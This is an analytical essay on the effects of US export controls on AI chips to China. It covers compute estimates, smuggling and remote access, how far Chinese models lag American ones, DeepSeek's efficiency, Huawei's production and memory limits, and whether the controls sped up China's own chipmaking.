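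The effect is larger for new chips than for the total stock. IFP estimated that if the United States banned all AI chip exports to China in 2026 and nobody smuggled any, the United States would gain 31 times as much new compute as China that year. However, IFP also estimated that the H200 rule could allow exports to China of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of everything China could manufacture in 2026.

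### Might China have built the first million-chip cluster?

Allen made the boldest claim about the controls in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025. He said that if the Biden administration had not blocked exports of advanced chips, it was "possible, perhaps even likely" that China would have built the first cluster of a million AI chips. The largest cluster in March 2025 had just over 200,000. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, has also argued that Chinese clusters could have been much larger than American ones.

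A shortage of electricity would probably not have stopped China. A million H100s and the equipment around them need about 1.4 gigawatts, and China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024. It can also build large facilities quickly.

Money and supply would have been harder. By Allen's figures, leading chips cost $25,000 to $60,000 each, so a million would cost $25 billion to $60 billion, excluding buildings and power. Unless the government paid or several companies shared the cost, a single Chinese company would have had to spend as much on one site as Alibaba planned to spend in total over three years. Nvidia would also have had to promise one customer a million chips while American companies were competing for every chip it could make. In 2024, the four largest American cloud companies together bought about 1.3 million of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes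 the H100.

Someone in China would also have had to make this bet early, and there was little sign before the controls that anyone would. Chinese companies could buy A100s freely in 2021, yet Huawei's PanGu-α used less than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute. After ChatGPT, they would have had more reason to spend, but so did American companies. A Chinese cluster of a million chips was therefore possible, but calling it "perhaps even likely" is too strong unless the state had paid for it.

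The number of chips can also mislead. The 1.3 million H20s ordered have about as much processing power as 195,000 H100s, which is roughly that of the world's largest cluster. IFP pointed out that the order had more than six times as many chips as that cluster.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Many restricted chips reached Chinese companies anyway. SemiAnalysis found that China had far fewer H100s than its companies wanted, but that several cloud services and marketplaces there offered them in meaningful quantities. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would equal about 9 percent of the Chinese compute estimated above.

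A single intermediary could account for more than that. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), a business associate of Nvidia's former chief executive reportedly helped arrange $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed. At Allen's prices, $12 billion would buy 200,000 to 480,000 chips. Some may have gone to China, but nobody has published a reliable count.

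Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. A developer in Beijing can train a model in a Malaysian data centre over the internet without any chip entering China. National totals like CSIS's count chips by location, so they understate how much compute Chinese companies can use.

BIS did not restrict Chinese companies' remote access to chips until 19 November 2026. Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, far fewer than a company needs to train a leading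 model.

The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers might pass the chips on. Data centres that already rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. If rented chips have been keeping Chinese laboratories close to the frontier, their models should fall further behind during 2027.

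### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most comparisons cover open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best of these are Chinese, and on 3 December 2026 the leader was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares it with the first publicly available closed model to score as high on a broad index of ability. That model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, came out 93 days before 3 December. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and by this measure it grows every day until a better open model appears.

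The lag is longer in computer security. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model for this work, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older Chinese models. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

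Developers can tune models to do well on famous tests, which may make Chinese models look closer to American ones than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models trailed closed ones by about four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, thinks closed models tend to be more reliable than open models with similar scores. All these figures leave out models that American companies have built but not released, so the gap between the laboratories may be wider.

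For users, however, the release date matters as much as the score. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service in October, before releasing the weights. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model ranked behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on another index at the time. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 in September, so by that measure the best Chinese model was weeks behind.

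### Turning compute into months

Estimating how much of the lag comes from the controls requires converting a shortage of compute into a delay. Epoch found that the compute used to train the largest models grew four- to fivefold a year. Better methods have also reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of roughly three each year. Together, these trends have the same effect as multiplying the compute used to train the best models by about 13.5 a year (4.5 × 3).

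A country with 1/k of its rival's compute, and equally good methods, would then be ln k / ln 13.5 years behind. With k = 9.3, the lag is 0.86 years, or about ten months. If China had bought 20 to 25 percent of the chips without the controls, k would be three or four and the lag five to six months. On those figures, the controls added four to five months. They added about two months if China would have bought 15 percent, and almost nothing if 10 percent.

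The formula wrongly treats each country as one laboratory. American companies use much of their compute to serve customers and divide the rest among several competing laboratories. A Chinese company that puts most of its chips into one model can get closer to American models than national compute totals suggest. The formula is therefore better for comparing the two scenarios than for predicting the lag, which on most measures is less than ten months.

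### Why a small lag does not show that the controls failed

Chinese companies' complaints suggest that the controls have left them with fewer good chips than they would otherwise have bought, even if the best Chinese model is only four months behind. In May 2025 an executive in Tencent's cloud business called the shortage of chips its "most severe problem". When Beijing relaxed its own import limits in July 2026, analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said it wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck".

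The controls could also have reduced China's compute while something else made up for the loss, such as smuggling, rented chips or copying. In that case, China's lag would grow if American officials and companies closed off those routes.

Without the controls, Chinese companies might have caught up completely. If the lag is four months and the controls added two to five months to it, the best Chinese model would otherwise be somewhere between two months behind the best American model and one month ahead. Rough equality is more plausible than a Chinese lead, because a company that is ahead has nobody to copy.

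The history of the lag does not show which of these explanations is right. Chinese models were further behind before the controls than they are now, but that does not mean the controls helped them. The release of ChatGPT, just after the controls began, led Chinese companies to invest much more in language models, and once American companies had shown what worked, following them was easier. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert found it surprising that the American lead in compute had not produced a growing lead in ability.

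American companies that make open-weight models provide a rough comparison group, since no export rule limits their access to chips. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the best closed models, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon has more compute than any Chinese laboratory, so a lag of several months can have causes other than a shortage of chips, such as less skilled researchers or less commitment to building the best model. These could also explain part of the Chinese lag.

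### How much did Chinese laboratories copy?

A company can train its model on answers from a better one, a method called distillation. This saves compute because the company benefits from the work that went into training the better model. American companies have repeatedly accused Chinese laboratories of distillation, and in 2026 they strengthened their defences against it. For about two months that summer and autumn, Chinese companies released no model that attracted much attention, and some observers concluded that they could not advance without copying.

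In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese columnist 佘 (2026) presents Kimi K3.1 Pro as a counterexample, because Moonshot improved its model while the stronger defences were in place. Moonshot had also credited the success of its previous model, Kimi K3, to original changes in the network's design and training method.

This is fair evidence against the claim that Chinese laboratories can only copy, but it does not show how much copying helped. Moonshot could have trained a new design partly on answers from American models, perhaps collected before the defences improved. Chinese laboratories' progress over a few months without easy access to American models would be a much better test than a single release.

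If copying has been important, it also limits how far the controls can widen the gap, because Chinese laboratories can repeat each American advance with less compute than the American company needed to make it. But they would always stay somewhat behind, since they can copy a model only after they can use it.

### DeepSeek and the shortage of chips

Critics of the controls most often cite DeepSeek. Liang Wenfeng, who ran the hedge fund High-Flyer, founded the company in 2023. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 A100s before the controls began, and DeepSeek trained its best-known models on H800s, which were legal to export to China until October 2023. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* therefore concludes that DeepSeek's success partly reflects failures in how the United States first carried out the controls. If the 2022 rule had covered the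 H800, DeepSeek would have had to rely on older, smuggled or rented chips.

DeepSeek may have had better chips as well. An American official told Reuters in June 2025 that the company had obtained large numbers of H100s despite the controls. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a model about as good as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and reported that training it had taken 2.788 million hours of chip time. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800 chips, so the run lasted about eight weeks. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, it would have cost about $5.6 million. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, alarmed investors sold Nvidia shares, and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. If good models cost so little to train, neither American spending nor American export controls seemed likely to matter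 much.

But $5.6 million covers only the final training run. It excludes the price of the chips, staff pay, and all the earlier experiments and failed runs. Allen told Congress that it was unfair to compare this figure with the hundreds of millions that American companies require. Dario Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek and who supports the controls, argued that V3 roughly matched American models seven to ten months older and cost not much less than the usual fall in prices would predict.

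Liang did not think efficiency had solved the problem. In July 2024 he said, in a translation that Allen quotes, that DeepSeek had never been short of money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He had little reason to exaggerate the success of an American policy, although he might have hoped for help from Beijing. Consistent with his remark, DeepSeek temporarily stopped selling credit to developers in February 2025, after R1 had made it famous, because it lacked the servers to meet demand.

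Allen also cites Liang as saying that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much compute for the same results, and attributes this to the H800's disadvantages. But in the interview where Liang gave those figures, he attributed the difference to weaker model designs, training methods and use of data, so better chips alone would not have removed it.

### Did scarcity make DeepSeek efficient?

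Some of DeepSeek's engineering was clearly a response to the controls. The H800's slow links left its processors idle while data moved between chips, so DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication, and scheduled the work so that chips could calculate and exchange data at the same time. They would have had less reason to do this with H100s.

DeepSeek's other savings are harder to attribute to a shortage of chips. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each word, a sparse design like those Google had tried years before. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers, which Nvidia had designed its Hopper chips to support. American companies with plenty of chips wanted such savings too, because a cheaper model earns more money and the computing power saved on one training run can go toward a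 larger one.

Many other Chinese companies faced the same chip shortage and did not produce anything like DeepSeek's V3, so scarcity was not enough. DeepSeek also had talented engineers, a rich owner and no pressure to sell products quickly. The controls may have made it more efficient, but without them it would probably have used most of the same methods on more chips and built a better model.

DeepSeek published most of its methods, and American laboratories could use them with far more compute. The efficiency gains that did result from the chip shortage therefore could not give China a lasting advantage.

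### When the United States restricted models instead

In June 2026 the US government used the same export-control powers on AI models. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June, and they returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The 19-day withdrawal is very unlikely to have changed which country led, because most estimates of China's lag are many times longer.

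It could not have kept the underlying abilities from other countries for long either. While the models were still unavailable, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had advanced so far that restricting Anthropic's Mythos model no longer made much sense. Epoch later put the lag in computer security at six to seven months, which suggests that he was a little early. But a ban on a model would have to last longer than that lag to do more than postpone access. Chips are much harder to replace. A laboratory that could not buy H100s in 2024 had less compute for every model it trained until it found something as good.

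The withdrawal may have had more effect on how American companies release models. OpenAI at first limited access to GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although the president had called for a voluntary framework in an executive order that month and said it created no licensing requirement.

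## Did export controls speed up China's own chip industry?

Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips have a good reason to buy Huawei's. Critics think the export controls gave the United States a few months' lead in AI models but will make China's chip industry stronger later. Supporters reply that China was already trying to build that industry, and that restrictions on chipmaking machines have kept it small.

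### How an AI chip is made

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia or Huawei design the chip using specialised software, most of it from American companies. A factory then prints the design onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, using a lithography machine, which projects patterns of light. After many rounds of printing, etching and coating, the factory cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. Some dies have defects, and the share that work is called the yield.

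A processor sits idle while it waits for data, so the best AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is a stack of memory dies. In the last step, packaging, a company mounts the processor dies and the HBM side by side on a base with thousands of fine connections.

| Step | Leading companies | Main Chinese company | What the controls restrict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Nvidia, AMD | Huawei | Huawei's access to American design software |
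| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | SMEE | ASML's most advanced machines and some older ones |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC | TSMC's work for Huawei, and SMIC's purchases of advanced tools |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT | Sales of HBM to China, and of some tools for making it |
| Packaging | TSMC | JCET | Some tools for stacking and connecting dies |

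Lithography is probably the hardest step to replace. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, and the Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print coarser patterns because they use light with a longer wavelength. A factory can still make fine features with them by printing the same layer two, three or four times, but this takes longer and causes more defects.

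SMIC makes its best chips this way. Chipmakers name each generation of technology in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. According to AEI, SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 percent. SMIC also takes about eight months to turn a wafer into one of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, while TSMC needs about three for similar work, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware.

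### Why controls on tools and on chips can have opposite effects

A ban on selling a product to China harms the Chinese companies that use it and helps those that make a substitute. When the United States stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips there, Alibaba lost a supplier and Huawei lost its strongest competitor. Restrictions on chipmaking tools likewise deprived SMIC of suppliers and reduced competition for Chinese toolmakers. Huawei's AI business therefore gains customers from the chip controls, but the tool controls limit how many chips SMIC can make for it.

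Huawei would have grown fastest if the United States had restricted only chips, because it would have had a protected market and a manufacturer with the best machines. Restricting only tools would have slowed Huawei the most, since it would have had to compete against Nvidia with chips made on worse machines. American policy moved toward restricting only tools when the government allowed sales of the H200, but Beijing's import limits then protected Huawei much as the American ban had.

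Market shares exaggerate how much this protection has helped Chinese companies to produce. The research firm TrendForce expected Chinese AI chips to take 50 percent of the domestic market in 2026, and analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect much more. But if a country buys 90 foreign chips and 10 domestic ones, and foreign sales then stop, the domestic share rises from 10 to 100 percent with no increase in domestic production.

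### What if SMIC had been able to buy the best machines?

In *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the historian Chris Miller writes that SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 without American pressure on the Dutch government. He thinks SMIC would probably have bought many more with help from the Chinese state, and become the largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC. Western companies would have invested less, expecting SMIC to drive down prices. CXMT could also have made better memory.

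Miller writes that Huawei's largest source of AI chips in 2025 was a shell company that had illegally obtained more than two million of them from TSMC.

The counterfactual requires only a small change to history, since SMIC was ready to buy EUV machines and needed only the Dutch government's permission. But SMIC could have reached second place and remained much smaller than TSMC, which makes nearly all of the world's advanced AI chips. Samsung and Intel could buy EUV machines and still fell far behind TSMC.

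The United States would also have had to avoid restricting SMIC afterwards. In December 2020 it put SMIC on the Entity List, a register of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. ASML's machines contain American parts, and even the older models need specialised maintenance about every six months, so SMIC might have struggled to keep EUV machines running.

Miller's argument also concerns the ban on EUV machines, which came three years before the October 2022 controls. Without the 2022 controls, SMIC would still have had no EUV machines. Those controls made it harder for SMIC to buy other advanced tools, but they left large gaps. AEI notes that Chinese companies had about two years to stockpile DUV machines before the Netherlands tightened its own rules in September 2024, and estimates that they bought about 90 of the most useful kind in 2024 alone. *Throwing sand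 in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) found that exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose after American restrictions. The EUV ban has therefore probably held SMIC back more than the 2022 tool controls.

### Did the controls make China try harder?

CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the main effect of the controls since 2022 has been faster adoption of Chinese products. Its best evidence is Chinese chip toolmakers' share of their home market, which was 10 to 15 percent before the controls tightened, although the state had supported them since 2014. Their share rose from 25 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025, above the government's target of 30 percent.

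CSIS's explanation is that Chinese chipmakers had resisted buying domestic tools because foreign ones were better, but the risk of losing their foreign suppliers changed their minds. The gains probably came mostly from factories that make older kinds of chip, so they don't contradict Miller's view that China has fallen behind in making advanced ones.

Some of CSIS's other evidence is weaker. CSIS says that China's chip output fell by 9.8 percent in 2022 after the controls began, but they began in October, so they cannot explain most of that year's fall.

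China was also trying hard long before October 2022:

- In 2014 the government set up a national chip fund of 139 billion yuan, and the next year it set a target of supplying 70 percent of the country's chips from domestic factories by 2025.
- In 2016 investors and a local government founded CXMT, now China's leading maker of computer memory.
- In April 2018 the United States banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a telecommunications company that had broken an agreement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks, and recovered only after President Trump agreed to lift the ban.
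- In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, and in 2020 it stopped TSMC from making chips for the company.
- By July 2022 SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips, which it had made without EUV machines.

Huawei had launched its first Ascend chip for training AI in 2019. China's ideas of making AI chips and getting by with older machines therefore predated the 2022 controls. Chinese companies had already learned from ZTE's collapse that they could suddenly lose their American suppliers.

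The growth of the national chip fund allows a crude estimate of how much the later controls increased state funding. The fund's second phase, in 2019, was worth 204 billion yuan, 47 percent more than the first. If the third phase had grown by the same proportion, it would have been worth 300 billion, but the government announced 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in May 2024. On that basis, the later controls account for at most about 44 billion yuan ($6 billion), although the sanctions on ZTE and Huawei may already have enlarged the 2019 phase. The fund is only part of China's public support for chipmakers, which CSIS puts at about $150 billion.

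Despite all that money, Chinese factories supplied only about 30 percent of the country's chips in 2025, less than half the target. Chinese toolmakers' share of the market also stayed low until 2021, after ZTE's collapse and the sanctions on Huawei. The controls therefore seem to have changed Chinese companies' purchases more than their government's goals.

Chinese toolmakers might eventually have taken over their home market even without export controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out that China dominates production of equipment for making solar cells, which the United States never restricted. Naura, a leading Chinese maker of chip tools, is also a leader in solar equipment. CSIS thinks the two industries turned out differently mainly because chip tools are much more complicated. If so, the controls sped up a change that was already likely for simpler tools,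 but could not make the hardest ones much easier to build.

### What happened to companies under controls?

Several studies have compared Chinese companies that lost access to American products with similar companies that did not. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers the clearest comparison. It examines a 2007 American rule on goods with military uses. The US government drafted a list of 77 product categories but removed 18 before the rule took effect, so companies that had imported the removed products could serve as a control group for those that had imported the other 59.

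Relative to the control group, the companies affected by the rule imported 89.5 percent less of the restricted goods from the United States by value. They could not fully replace these goods with imports from other countries, since their total imports of them fell by 55.4 percent. The companies spent 49.1 percent more on research and development and applied for 41.3 percent more patents. But their sales fell by 3.4 percent, so the additional research did not quickly make them more successful.

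Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods applied for 361 percent more patents on related technology, but this was an increase of only 0.07 applications per supplier a year, from about one for every 50 suppliers to one for every 11. Liu and colleagues had to identify these suppliers from tax records that began in 2014, so the sample probably leaves out many that had failed by then.

Some of the results for importers are also weaker than others. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected company with a very similar one, the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant, although the increase in patents was. With another method that required a much smaller sample, the increase in total patents was also no longer significant. The government chose the 18 products partly because they had less military value, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

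Companies that the United States names individually on its Entity List seem to fare worse. *Technological Decoupling* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) compared 182 listed companies with similar unlisted ones. The listed companies produced fewer patents, and their patents were cited less. The whole decline in the number of patents came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) found that listing reduced revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and assets by 36 percent, but did not make companies noticeably more likely to fail. Some of this business may have moved to new, unlisted companies, which could not be detected in the data.

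Studies of the Entity List disagree. Albertson and colleagues mention several that found more research and patents among listed companies. The disagreement may come partly from differences in how the studies chose comparison groups and counted patents.

The findings are more consistent for suppliers. Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in patents among Chinese companies whose technology the sanctioned fields relied on, similar to the result for suppliers under the 2007 rule. This supports CSIS's claim that controls help Chinese companies that can replace a foreign supplier. But patents are a poor measure of whether a company can make something as difficult as an EUV machine, and none of these studies measured how many advanced chips China produced.

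### How much does Huawei make?

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's report for the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the total processing power of the AI chips that Huawei and Nvidia were expected to make. Huawei's total was about 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. These widely quoted figures came from a scenario generous to Huawei, which assumed that it would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest estimate then available. In the middle scenario, Huawei's total started below 3 percent of Nvidia's and fell to 1 percent by 2027.

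Huawei did better than McGuire's middle case. Epoch AI estimates that it produced 800,000 chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Adjusted for processing power, Huawei's 2026 chips are equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, which is 3.8 percent of Nvidia's 23 million and close to McGuire's generous case.

That figure overstates what China can make by itself. In 2025 many of Huawei's processor dies came from TSMC, and much of its memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The United States announced restrictions on HBM sales to China in December 2024, about a month before they took full effect. Samsung shipped seven million stacks in that month, according to SemiAnalysis figures in The Decoder. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The table gives Epoch's estimate of the memory in this year's chips.

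| Memory | Huawei chip | Number in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled or smuggled HBM | Ascend 910C | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 |
| Smuggled HBM | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips depend on foreign HBM, and only 16 percent use Chinese HBM. Even that 16 percent may be too high, since *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not said where its HBM came from.

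The shortage has made Huawei's chips expensive. In September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for an Ascend 950DT card, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Memory was scarce worldwide in 2026, so the controls explain only part of the increase. Nvidia's B300 costs about $40,000 and has almost seven times the processing power, or about six times as much per dollar. For work that depends mainly on memory speed, the B300 gives only nearly twice as much per dollar. Few companies would choose Huawei if they could freely buy from Nvidia, so Huawei's sales depend heavily on American controls and Beijing's import limits.

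More memory would not be enough for Huawei to catch up. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much processing power from each gigabyte. That gives Nvidia almost 200 times (73 × 2.7) the total processing power Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM alone. Epoch expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times by 2028. But Nvidia will then get nine times as much processing power from each gigabyte, because TSMC can make better processors than SMIC, so the overall gap will still be about 100 times. Export controls on chipmaking tools contribute to both the memory gap and the processor gap.

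Better software could be a more lasting benefit of the controls for Huawei. Its programming tools are much less mature than Nvidia's, but they improve when leading laboratories use them and report problems. The shortage of Nvidia chips gives Chinese laboratories a reason to do so. Epoch thinks this process has only begun, and that the laboratories still prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

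### The next few years or the 2030s?

Supporters of the controls mostly look at the years up to about 2030. In The Cipher Brief, Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, says the controls give the United States time to extend its lead. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security expects China to build a fully domestic AI chip industry eventually, but thinks it matters more whether American companies help China compete today.

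Critics of the controls look further ahead, usually without giving a date. Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, accepts that the controls have delayed Chinese projects but argues that a self-sufficient China would be a stronger competitor in the long run. American companies would have permanently lost customers, and the US government could no longer threaten China's supply.

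A rough comparison suggests that critics of the controls would have to look beyond 2030 for China's gains to outweigh its losses. McGuire considered what would happen if Nvidia sold three million H200s to China in 2026. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100, so on Epoch's figures this would be about 13 percent of Nvidia's output for the year. If Chinese companies would have bought that many without any controls, they lost the equivalent of 13 percent of Nvidia's output in one year. In Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes chips equivalent to 12 to 18 million H100s, or 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. Even if Huawei would have made nothing in 2030 without the controls, which is very unlikely given what China was doing before 2022, China's gain that year would only roughly equal its 2026 loss as a share of Nvidia's output. China would also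 have several other years of losses to make up.

The controls can therefore leave China with more computing power overall only if its chipmakers keep gaining well into the 2030s, which probably requires Chinese EUV machines. CSIS reports that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype with the help of former ASML engineers and parts from older machines. Epoch does not expect Chinese chipmakers to benefit from such machines until after 2030. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has promised that China will be more than 70 percent self-sufficient across the chip supply chain by 2028. Rasser finds this believable for older chips and packaging but not for the processors that run AI. China missed its last 70 percent target by a wide margin.

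China's chip production in the 2030s matters more if AI takes longer to become powerful enough to affect the balance between the United States and China. If AI reaches that point by 2030, China will have had too few chips in the most important years, and a strong chip industry later may not make up for that. If it takes until 2040, a few years of scarcity will matter much less than whether China can by then make as many advanced chips as it wants.
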